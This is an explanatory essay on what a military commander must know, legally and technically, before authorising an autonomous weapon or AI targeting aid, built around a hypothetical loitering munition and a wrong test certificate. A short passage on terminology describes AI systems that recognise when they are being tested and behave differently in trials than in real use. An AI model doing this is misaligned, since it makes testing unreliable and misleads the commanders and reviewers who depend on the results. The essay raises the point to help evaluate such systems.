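# What a Commander Needs to Know About an AI System Before Authorising Its Use in War

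## What the commander is deciding

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many kinds of work, from logistics to reading satellite images. Two uses directly affect who gets killed. Some weapons find and strike targets on their own once a person has switched them on. Other systems sort through images, signals and reports and recommend targets or plans to a person, who then decides. In both cases a commander must authorise the use and answer for its effects, but the justification for authorising it would rest mostly on other people's work. Engineers chose the training data and testers ran the trials, perhaps years earlier and in a different climate.

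The epistemic threshold for an act is the minimum a decision-maker must know, and how certain they must be of it, before authorising that act. The threshold for using AI systems in combat is becoming a practical question for more and more officers. Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a US command devoted to such systems, Vincent (2026) reported on plans for it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

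### Buying, authorising, striking

The commander's decision is easy to confuse with two others. One is the decision to acquire the weapon. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding, which means making it available for operational use. Some defensive and non-lethal systems are exempt.

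Once a weapon has been fielded, someone must still authorise its use. The directive requires that person to act with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and the orders in force. It also requires commanders of US operations to use each weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and operator training. A weapon can therefore pass every review before fielding and still be unsuitable for a particular valley, for example because nobody tested it against the vehicles that farmers drive there.

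Authorising a system for an operation also differs from approving a single strike. An officer approving a strike considers one target at a known place and time, and can ask questions such as who is standing nearby, what the building is for, and whether the attack can wait an hour. Authorising a system covers an area, a period and a kind of target, and perhaps many strikes. With an autonomous weapon, nobody will ask the commander to approve each strike.

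The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation mandated by the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict, bases much of its legal position on this point. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), users of these weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. They therefore have to judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. This takes more foresight than approving a strike on a target already in view.

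### A brigade commander and a loitering munition

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander is asked to release a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors find a target and then dives into it. It would search a 10 by 10 km area for mobile air-defence radars, the vehicles that locate aircraft for an enemy's missiles. In trials, the munition recognised 380 of 400 radar vehicles and misclassified 10 of 2,000 civilian trucks as radars. The brigade's intelligence staff expect the search area to contain 4 radars and 400 trucks.

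| | Radar vehicles | Civilian trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the trials | 400 | 2,000 |
| Number the munition classed as radars | 380 | 10 |
| Number expected in the box | 4 | 400 |

The trial counts describe the munition, while the expected counts describe the place. The two sets of counts come from different people, who can be wrong for different reasons. The mix of vehicles in the trials is also very different from the mix in the box.

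Weapons of roughly this kind exist. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, includes the Israeli Harpy among its examples. The Harpy has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s. A newer example is the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly use AI to select and engage targets without an operator.

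The ICRC wants a treaty that would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by their nature, and to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The radars would meet the first condition, but the box would fail the second because it has 400 trucks in it, so the brigade commander could not authorise the weapon's use there. The US Department of Defense's directive has no such rule. It requires senior reviewers to verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, so the commander could still decide whether to use it.

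### Target, system, evidence

A commander who asks whether the munition is "good to go" is asking whether the target is lawful, how well this system distinguishes lawful targets from everything else, and how good the evidence about its performance is. Different people can help answer each of these questions, and a good answer to one doesn't help answer the others.

The radars are among the easiest targets to judge for lawfulness. The ICRC lists military radars, along with tanks and warships, as military objectives by nature, because their contribution to the enemy's military action varies little with circumstances. Trucks are harder, because a civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it serves that use, and it may be carrying a family an hour later. Because the munition is autonomous, the commander also has to consider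 everything in the box that might set it off, rather than the one vehicle a single strike would target.

How well the munition tells targets from non-targets is a factual question. It can miss radars, and it can mistake trucks for radars. Its false-positive rate is the share of non-targets, here trucks, that it wrongly classes as targets. A high count of recognised radars does not show that this rate is low, because a munition that classed every vehicle it saw as a radar would have found all 400 radars.

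The trial counts could be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the system will perform in the box. The testers may have parked their trucks in the open on clear days, while the trucks in the box travel at night with tarpaulins over their loads. Perhaps nobody tried to fool the sensors in the trials, but the enemy will. Tested conditions are the terrain, weather, targets, civilian presence and enemy measures for which there is test evidence, and a score achieved under those conditions may not hold under others.

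People often confuse these questions. For example, "it only attacks radars" usually describes what the designers intended the weapon to attack, though it sounds like a claim about performance. At most, it tells the commander whether the intended target is lawful, not what the weapon will actually hit.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Department of Defense and the ICRC use nearly the same definition. According to the ICRC, the weapon is triggered when what its sensors detect matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or infrared signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon need not contain AI. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, but the Department's directive excludes them.

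The brigade commander's munition is autonomous under the Department of Defense's directive, even though the commander chose radars as the target. The directive has a separate category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group. A type of target is not, whether it is one particular model of tank or "any mobile air-defence radar in this box".

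The line is less clear in the field than on paper. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. The same hardware can also fall on either side of the line. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out an entire mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, however, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. A commander therefore needs to know which mode the drone will use on a given mission, because the product name doesn't indicate it.

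Decision-support systems recommend targets, assessments or plans to a person who decides. They draw on sources such as satellite imagery, social media feeds and mobile phone signals, according to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. If a munition's recognition software ran at brigade headquarters instead, it would produce a list of suspected radars, and an officer would examine each entry before ordering artillery fire. The software would make the same mistakes, such as listing a truck as a radar, but the officer would have a chance to catch them.

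A commander must know everything that matters about an autonomous weapon before activating it. The ICRC expects the user to understand how the sensors work, what the target profile is and what effects are likely in the circumstances, including the risk of error or malfunction. The user should also understand how the weapon reacts to enemy countermeasures such as spoofing, in which the enemy feeds its sensors false signals. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs, which are not autonomous. A commander who does not know whether a bomb is guided by GPS or by laser cannot tell how a smoke screen will affect it.

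For the decision-support system, the commander needs to know what data a recommendation is based on, how recent they are, and whether the war has changed since engineers trained the software. The ICRC warns that training data can lose their value quickly once fighting starts, because each side deliberately behaves in ways the other does not expect. When several such systems inform a single decision, an error in one can also spread to the others.

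The commander also needs to know the conditions in which staff will check the system's output. People show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and the ICRC considers it especially pronounced under stress. The ICRC calls an officer who approves attacks on the system's output alone a "human rubber stamp". It therefore matters a great deal whether the officer at headquarters has half a minute or half an hour for each suspected radar, and whether there is any other source to check it against. A rushed officer with no other source may add very little protection. The ICRC does accept that careful use of these tools can help forces spare civilians, and notes that some forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, as one input to the commander's judgement.

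### The law and the orders

Three principles of the law of war apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits them from launching an attack if the civilian harm they should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The principle of precautions requires them to take constant care to spare civilians and to do what is feasible to that end, including checking the target.

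Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where, against whom and how troops may use force. They can be much narrower than the law. A brigade might have permission to strike radars only on one side of a river, even though those on the other side are equally lawful targets. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. If the purpose is to let helicopters through before dawn, a munition that destroys a radar at noon does not help the operation, even though the radar is a lawful target and the strike may be within the rules of engagement.

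The Department of Defense ties these together in the term "unintended engagement", which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Its directive calls for weapons that keep the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels". This explicitly does not mean the lowest possible risk, which would require never engaging anything. The department thus wants a strike on a truck to be rare, but the definition leaves open how rare, and somebody has to decide that.

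### Words for how a system behaves

"It works" can mean several things, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order on AI in American national security, defines four of them separately. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is its ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed.

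The first of these definitions covers performance only "under given conditions", so the munition's trial counts are evidence of reliability only under the conditions of the trials. They are evidence about robustness only if the testers varied those conditions. Steerability would matter if the commander wanted the munition to pursue a narrower goal, such as attacking only radars with no trucks parked beside them, and the engineers had to make it do so. Controllability depends on the radio link as much as on the software. If jamming cuts the link once the munition enters the box, nobody can watch it or call it off, however well it recognises radars. The definitions contain no numbers, so a supplier can call a munition reliable in the White House's sense without saying how many trucks it mistook for radars, unless somebody has first written down what "as required" means.

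The military and AI safety researchers often use "situational awareness" differently. In military usage it means a grasp of the battlefield, and Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, uses "situation awareness" this way when listing what AI might improve for soldiers. Applied to the munition, it would cover whether the sensors pick up a truck that has just pulled in beside a radar. AI safety researchers often use the phrase for a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested. Calling that last ability "test recognition" is plainer and reserves "situational awareness" for the battlefield.

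Poor situational awareness leads to mistakes that a realistic enough trial could expose. But test recognition could make the trial unreliable, because a system that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. Adding another 2,000 trucks to the test range would not help. A narrow image classifier in a munition probably has little scope to behave this way, but a general-purpose language model that drafts attack plans at headquarters has much more.

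## What the law of war requires a commander to know

Most of the written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. The treaty doesn't mention AI or list what a commander must know about a weapon. It mostly sets out duties to act, such as checking a target and weighing the harm an attack will do, which a commander can't carry out without information.

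### Verifying the target

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Precautions are feasible if they are practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. A brigade with a spare surveillance drone may have to send it for a second look, but a brigade doesn't break the law by not having one.

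The brigade commander has no particular vehicle to verify before releasing the loitering munition. The commander can check only what is in the search area and which of those things the munition might identify as a radar. Much of the duty to verify an autonomous weapon's target is therefore a duty to know about the system.

The commander also has to know what the alternatives were. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely piloted drone could do the same job, with a person looking at each vehicle first, the law may require the drone. The ICRC also does not accept that a built-in safeguard, such as a self-deactivation mechanism, fulfils the duty to take precautions by itself. Germany is more permissive, according to *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and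 Use*, a study by Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Germany holds that people need not exercise physical control at all times if they have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will act foreseeably once activated.

States also disagree about when an attack begins, which affects how late a commander may still gather information. The ICRC treats every engagement by an autonomous weapon as an attack that began when a person activated it, so the legal judgements have to come before activation. The United States has argued that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. This disagreement matters less for the munition, at least if nobody can reach it by radio, because its release is then the last moment at which anyone can decide anything.

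With a decision-support system, a person can check the particular target, so the argument is about how much checking was feasible. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as targets. One source told the magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. That check establishes almost nothing about whether someone is a combatant, so an army that had more time available would struggle to describe it as everything feasible.

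### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander's decision on what the commander had reason to believe at the time. The classic case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through Finnmark, in the far north of Norway, in late 1944. He expected the Soviet army to pursue him, so he ordered his troops to evacuate the inhabitants and destroy their homes to deny the Soviets shelter, but the pursuit did not come. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge but convicted him of others. The judges found that he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" given the conditions at the time, even if he was wrong.

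Honest belief would be a weak standard for a commander who knows nothing about the munition they are releasing. They might honestly believe that it attacks only radars because nobody has told them otherwise. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a more demanding test in its 2003 judgment of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the tribunal asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected. This is the reasonable commander standard, which compares a commander's judgment with what a competent officer would have concluded in the same position.

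This standard excuses some mistakes, but not every kind of ignorance. If the munition's test report was in the brigade's files and nobody opened it, the information was available. The answer is less clear if the report was classified above the commander's level, or if only a statistician could have understood it, and neither judgment dealt with a similar case. A reasonable commander would probably ask somebody to explain the figures, and might refuse to release the munition if nobody could.

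Available information also goes out of date. The ICRC expects attackers to keep collecting and analysing it until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. A two-year-old trial report may still describe the munition well enough, but it can't show how many trucks are on the road at the time of the attack.

### Presuming civilian status

Under Article 50, an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. That rule would seem to cover a farmer's truck but not a military radar.

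The United States long rejected any such presumption. The original 2015 text of its Law of War Manual quoted both articles but denied that customary law contained the rule, as *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts. That commentary comes from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy. Another of the institute's commentaries on the revision quotes one of the manual's reasons, which was that fighters might exploit a presumption by mixing with civilians, putting more civilians at risk. The drafters also feared that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows.

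In July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position, and its revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. The presumption is the starting point for a good-faith judgement. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, said the new edition brought "greater clarity". A third Lieber Institute commentary criticises the manual for not specifying how much information overcomes the presumption. That criticism seems fair, because "indicates" could cover anything from a weak suspicion to near-certainty.

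How much the revision changed is also disputed. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, sets out the argument that an earlier edition had already come close to stating the presumption. But it also quotes an Army legal handbook that explicitly denied the presumption for objects and told commanders to apply the same good-faith test to every target.

When an autonomous weapon is used, an engineer has already decided how closely an object must match the target profile before the munition strikes. A commander who does not know this threshold cannot predict how the munition will treat a vehicle whose status is in doubt, and so can't tell whether releasing it is compatible with the presumption of civilian status. The problem is worse when the intended targets resemble civilian objects. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy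 soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily set it off.

If the software labels an entry "probable" in a list of suspected radars, the officer at headquarters reading the list needs to know what the software's designers meant by that word before deciding whether any doubt remains.

### Weapons whose effects nobody can limit

Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Reviewers should stop weapons that are indiscriminate by nature before they reach a brigade. But other weapons are lawful in some places and indiscriminate in others, so the commander has to judge whether such a weapon would be indiscriminate where it will be used.

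The ICRC considers an attack "tantamount to blind firing" if users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects in the circumstances. Its examples include activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it, and activating a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it. By that reasoning, the second attack would be unlawful even if the road turned out to be empty, because the user had no basis for expecting the attack to be safe.

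The ICRC is especially doubtful about weapons that go on learning after activation, and about complex swarms, whose behaviour people can predict only as a distribution of probabilities. It concludes that such weapons and swarms, if they rely on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature. But an artillery shell's point of impact is also a matter of probability, and gunners fire shells lawfully every day. Gunners have good evidence about how widely their shells will scatter, while the user of a learning weapon may lack similar evidence about the range of its behaviour.

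Bruun and colleagues describe a further dispute over the word "specific". Some hold that a class of targets can be a specific military objective, while others insist that with autonomous weapons it must be one particular target. If the strict reading is right, "any mobile air-defence radar in this box" is not specific enough, and a commander could not lawfully release the munition on that basis, however much they knew about it.

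### Six things a user should know

In November 2022, SIPRI brought 27 legal experts from states, international organisations and universities to Stockholm to discuss such questions. They thought the user of an autonomous weapon should know at least six kinds of thing, which Bruun and colleagues list. The right-hand column below applies them to the brigade's munition.

| What the user should know | For the munition over the box |
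|---|---|
| What kinds of people or objects the weapon could strike | Radars, and anything it mistakes for one |
| What influences whether and when it strikes | How close a match it needs, and how long it searches |
| What in the environment could affect it | Darkness, dust, tarpaulins over loads |
| How and when the user can interact with it | Whether a recall order would get through jamming |
| What bears on the lawfulness of the attack | Civilian traffic, and what the radars contribute to the enemy's operations |
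| The risk of error, malfunction and misidentification | 10 of 2,000 trucks in the trials, plus whatever the trials left out |

Several participants thought that requiring deep technical knowledge of the programming would be neither legally nor practically feasible. One suggested that users need to understand how an algorithm works if it recommends actions, but not necessarily if it only describes things. That distinction looks weak, because an officer who believes software that misidentifies a truck as a radar can order a strike that kills the driver, even if the software never recommended one.

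No one person needs to have all six kinds of knowledge. The United States has argued that different people in a command carry out different parts of the duty to take precautions. The intelligence staff might know the traffic and a technician might know the sensors. This division is sensible and probably unavoidable, but the technician may know that tarpaulins confuse the sensors, and the intelligence staff may know that local drivers use tarpaulins, without anyone putting the two facts together. The commander has to make sure that somebody does so before release.

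The law sets no maximum failure rate for a weapon. Bruun and colleagues found that states disagree on how much uncertainty the law tolerates, though they agree that it doesn't demand absolute certainty. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, which lawyers still rely on heavily, a commander who has even slight doubt about a target is expected to seek more information.

### If only results count

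Some states and experts would object to most of this. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in an earlier SIPRI report also called *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describe two ways of reading the law. One is that it regulates only effects, so an army may use any combination of people and machines as long as the effects it anticipates or causes are lawful. The other is that it also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. The researchers found no general answer in the law to what part people must play.

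The argument for judging weapons by their results is serious. A truck driver has an interest in not being hit, whether or not the commander understood the software. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whose 2023 article Bo was answering, argues that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than soldiers because they have no human biases or negative emotions. If he is right, insisting on weapons that commanders can explain could lead to more civilian deaths.

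Bo replies that nobody has good statistics on human error in targeting, so there is no clear benchmark for the comparison. She adds that recognising an object is not the same as judging whether it is a lawful target. The treaty's wording also supports her view, because Article 57 is addressed to people and the rule on proportionality concerns the harm an attacker expects.

The two readings are closer than they seem, though, on what a commander must know. The commander has to decide before the results are known, so even if only results matter, the commander needs grounds for predicting them. Those grounds need not include knowing how the weapon works inside. A gunner can rely on a fuse with a long record of working without knowing any of the chemistry, and perhaps a commander could rely on the munition in the same way.

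The ICRC wants an explanation of how the weapon works as well as a record of its results. The explanation is most useful when conditions change. A long record over open desert helps a commander little in a wooded valley, but knowing what the sensors respond to might at least suggest what could go wrong there. Where the weapon has already flown hundreds of times, it is much easier to accept the reading of the law that requires only a record of results.

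### Intent and recklessness

A commander who didn't know enough about an AI system may have broken the law of war without committing a war crime. However, Bruun and colleagues report broad agreement that an incident does not violate the law if it came from an error that nobody intended or foresaw and the attacking side had taken enough care. Nobody has settled how much care is enough.

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must also prove their state of mind. Bo (2022) explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Additional Protocol I makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully", which lawyers have interpreted to include recklessness, meaning seeing a risk and going ahead anyway. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), is narrower because its Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. Justice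 in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) cites the court's Katanga case as confirming that recklessness is not enough.

Even the ICC counts virtual certainty as intent. A commander who releases a munition knowing that it is practically bound to hit civilians can't use the hope that it would hit a radar as a defence. A commander who sees a serious risk to civilians and ignores it probably could not be convicted at the ICC, though a national court applying the Protocol's standard might convict.

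Bo points to other gaps. Neither treaty makes it a crime merely to fail to take precautions, and neither defines an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that strikes without distinction, as a separate war crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal and the ICC have prosecuted such attacks as attacks on civilians, but the charge fits awkwardly because someone who attacks indiscriminately may not be aiming at civilians or at anything else in particular.

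Lowering the standard would have limited effect. *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (Bo, 2021) considers weaker forms of intent for people who work with these systems. According to the Asser Institute's summary of the article, even those would not be met in most scenarios, partly because autonomy changes what the people involved are aware of. Recklessness also depends on awareness, since a person has to see a risk in order to disregard it. Article 57 plainly favours asking for the test report, but a commander who reads it and goes ahead is more exposed to prosecution than one who never asks for it.

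As of Bo's 2025 article, no one had faced prosecution for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Heller is not especially troubled by the prospect of unpunished accidents. He argues that a soldier who fires a normally reliable missile without suspecting a fault is not a criminal if it malfunctions and kills civilians, and sees no reason to treat autonomous weapons differently. Bo accepts that this gap in accountability already exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. She argues that armies too often use the word "mistake" for failures that their own procedures caused.

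### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Command responsibility appears to avoid the problem because it does not require actual knowledge. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If an autonomous weapon were a subordinate, a commander who should have known that it would attack civilians might be liable for failing to prevent the attack.

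Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that an autonomous cyber weapon can be a commander's subordinate. Like a soldier, it acts within a system of command even when it makes its own choices. A commander can instruct, monitor, replace or withdraw it. Whether this amounts to effective control depends on the weapon's design. A weapon that reports each target before striking is probably under control. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is a harder case because it operated inside a network its operators had no connection to.

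This has an odd consequence. The less a commander can supervise a weapon, the weaker the case for effective control, and so for command responsibility. Someone who released a munition with no radio link might have a better defence than someone who kept the link and watched the screen carelessly. (Releasing it might still breach Article 51 or 57.)

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison of AI weapons with soldiers. Commanders direct and withdraw every weapon they use, including howitzers, and this control does not make a weapon a subordinate. The ICC's signs of effective control include powers to promote and discipline, which make sense only for people. Her stronger objection is that command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, including its mental element, and a machine has no criminal intent. Treating the machine's human operator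 as the subordinate does not solve this problem if the operator made an honest mistake, because there is still no crime for the commander to have prevented.

Spadaro seems right about the law as it stands. The doctrine still applies when soldiers use an AI system to commit crimes, and it describes how superiors must supervise their subordinates. But it does not make a commander criminally responsible for a weapon's error.

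### Buyers and testers

The people best placed to foresee a fault are often those who bought, tested or approved the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude them from command responsibility because officials who authorise a weapon for military use have no effective control over it in battle. They leave these people's liability to other areas of law, such as claims for damages.

One proposal is to hold acquisition officials liable for faults they should have foreseen, much as command responsibility holds commanders liable for crimes they should have foreseen. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, uses that doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control over weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Bo, drawing on the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, raises the narrower possibility that individuals involved in these reviews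 might be criminally responsible for a serious failure to carry them out, if the duty also binds them.

The strongest argument for reaching further back is that a commander could otherwise easily be blamed for a fault that only testing on the range could have revealed. Bo describes studies of a similar problem in aviation accidents, where responsibility stayed with the pilot even though automation had taken over more and more of the flying.

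The objections are mostly practical. Years may pass between a purchase and a strike, with software updates and other people's decisions in between, so it may be very hard to prove that the official caused the death, and it may be impossible if the system is opaque. Foreseeability is also hard to establish, because an official might foresee that a recognition system will make errors, as they all do, without foreseeing the one that caused the death. A workable rule would probably have to cover more definite conduct, such as approving a weapon despite a known defect or leaving a failed trial out of the record.

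### A wrong test certificate

Suppose the munition misclassified 100 of the 2,000 trucks in its trials, but a clerk typed 10 on the certificate. The brigade commander reads the certificate and has a staff officer confirm that it covers this model and software version. The commander then releases the munition, which dives into a truck and kills the driver.

Of the 400 trucks in the box, the munition would mistake about 2 for radars at the rate on the certificate and about 20 at the true rate. A court applying the *Galić* test would ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the lower figure. The commander has a good defence against any accusation based on the difference, because a brigade can't rerun the trials and nothing about the certificate looked wrong.

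The certificate does not resolve the first 2. Even if it had been accurate, it meant the commander should expect the munition to misidentify about 2 trucks as radars, in a box with only 4 radars. On the ICRC's reading, releasing the munition there was an indiscriminate attack regardless of what the clerk typed. A state that took a more permissive view would still have to ask whether the risk was excessive and whether it was feasible to wait for traffic to thin out. It might also have to decide whether proportionality is the right test, because the rule usually concerns people near the target, and here the weapon would be aiming at the truck itself.

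The ICC looks unlikely to convict, because the commander neither meant to hit a truck nor was virtually certain of doing so. Under the Protocol's broader standard, a prosecutor could try to prove recklessness, but only about the risk stated in the certificate. On Spadaro's account, a charge based on command responsibility would fail, since a typing error is not a war crime and the munition can't commit one. Even if the munition counted as a subordinate, the commander had no reason to know the true rate. Reports of burnt-out trucks would begin to provide that reason, and a commander who kept releasing munitions despite them would be in a much worse legal position.

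Suppose the official who signed the certificate had noticed the missing zero. The commander would be no more to blame than before, but the state would find it hard to call the driver's death an innocent accident, because the official knew about the error. If the official belonged to the armed forces, Article 91 of the Protocol makes the state responsible for what the official did, and the state may owe compensation for any violation. Criminal liability for the official also makes most sense in cases like this.

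An accurate certificate can also mislead a commander. For example, a commander might rely on a certificate to use a system in a wooded valley at night, although it records that all the trials took place in open desert on clear days. If the commander sincerely believed the system would work there, that could have satisfied Rendulic's judges. It would be much harder to persuade Galić's judges that the commander had made reasonable use of the information available.

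## What others must establish before the system reaches the commander

Most of what a commander knows about a weapon comes from documents that other people have signed, so a clerk's typing error can mislead the commander. Lawyers certify that a force could use the weapon lawfully, testers certify its test scores, and senior officials approve it for service. Each signature covers a particular version of the weapon in particular uses, and the commander has to find out which ones.

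### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers do this before anyone knows where the weapon will be used, so they can't rule on a particular attack. They can reject a weapon or approve it on conditions, and those conditions are the most useful part of the review for a commander. A review of the loitering munition might approve it against air-defence radars in areas that civilian traffic has left. A commander who hears only that it "passed legal review" wouldn't know about those limits and might release it over 400 trucks.

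Lawyers who review an AI weapon depend heavily on testers. To judge whether it can tell a radar from a truck, they need the trial counts and a description of the trials, because otherwise they have only the supplier's claims.

Some states don't do these reviews. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Ukraine's delegate said that some parties to the Protocol have no review procedure, while some states outside it have effective ones, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. Two days later, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which has not joined the Protocol, said that each state reviews weapons according to its own obligations. A commander who borrows munitions from an ally shouldn't assume that they have been reviewed.

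Reviews also go out of date. If engineers retrain the munition's software to recognise a new model of radar, the change might also alter how the software classifies trucks, and the munition would then be running software the lawyers had not reviewed. At the September talks, Britain proposed a fresh review whenever a modification has a "material impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Other delegations argued over the word "substantial". Under either wording, somebody has to decide whether an update is big enough to require a new review, and the engineers who wrote it are often best placed to tell.

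### Two rounds of approval in Washington

The Department of Defense's directive of January 2023 sets out two approvals by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. At the first, the officials mostly check the design and some plans. The design must leave room for human judgement, plans for realistic tests must exist, and lawyers must have done a preliminary review. By the second, testers must have assessed the weapon's reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

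The word "realistic" is important here because the directive asks for confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. A trial with trucks parked in the open would fall well short of that. Testers would need people on the range trying to defeat the munition, perhaps by draping a radar in netting or fitting a truck with a dummy antenna. They would also have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the weapon does that nobody designed it to do.

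The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. A munition that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it would have to break off, and testers need to have seen it do so.

The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations as well as broken parts. A munition whose parts all work has therefore failed if it hits a truck that the enemy disguised as a radar. But a supplier who quotes a failure rate may have counted only the munitions that broke.

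The officials must also check the people and the controls. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services certify that operators have been trained to use the weapon lawfully, so the certification does not cover an untrained crew. The services must also review the training periodically so that both commanders and operators understand the weapon's limits.

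The directive sets no passing standard of its own, but makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". A commander told that senior officials approved the munition still has to ask what standard it met.

### Where an approval runs out

An earlier approval does not cover a variant if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. Under the directive, testing also continues once the weapon is in service. New software must pass tests showing that critical safety features still work, and the military service that owns the weapon must monitor its operating environment for changes that require new trials.

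Before fielding, testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour that turns up later. Quick corrections are useful in a war, but each one produces a less tested version. If a brigade received the munition in March and an update in April, its certificate may cover only the March version.

Operator-supervised defensive systems that intercept sudden attacks on bases or crewed ships are exempt from senior review, but they still need testing and legal review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Such need is most likely during a war, when a brigade is also most likely to receive an unfamiliar weapon. So a commander who hears that officials have approved the munition should ask whether they reviewed it or waived the review.

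The directive covers only weapons, so it probably excludes the headquarters software that lists suspected radars. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon applies its definition to the wrong thing. Software can already fuse sensor feeds and match targets to drones, and CSIS expects it soon to do so with no person deciding. CSIS would count such software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. That would bring some of the excluded software under the directive. But CSIS keeps the test of selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention, so a program that only recommends targets to an officer would still not be covered.

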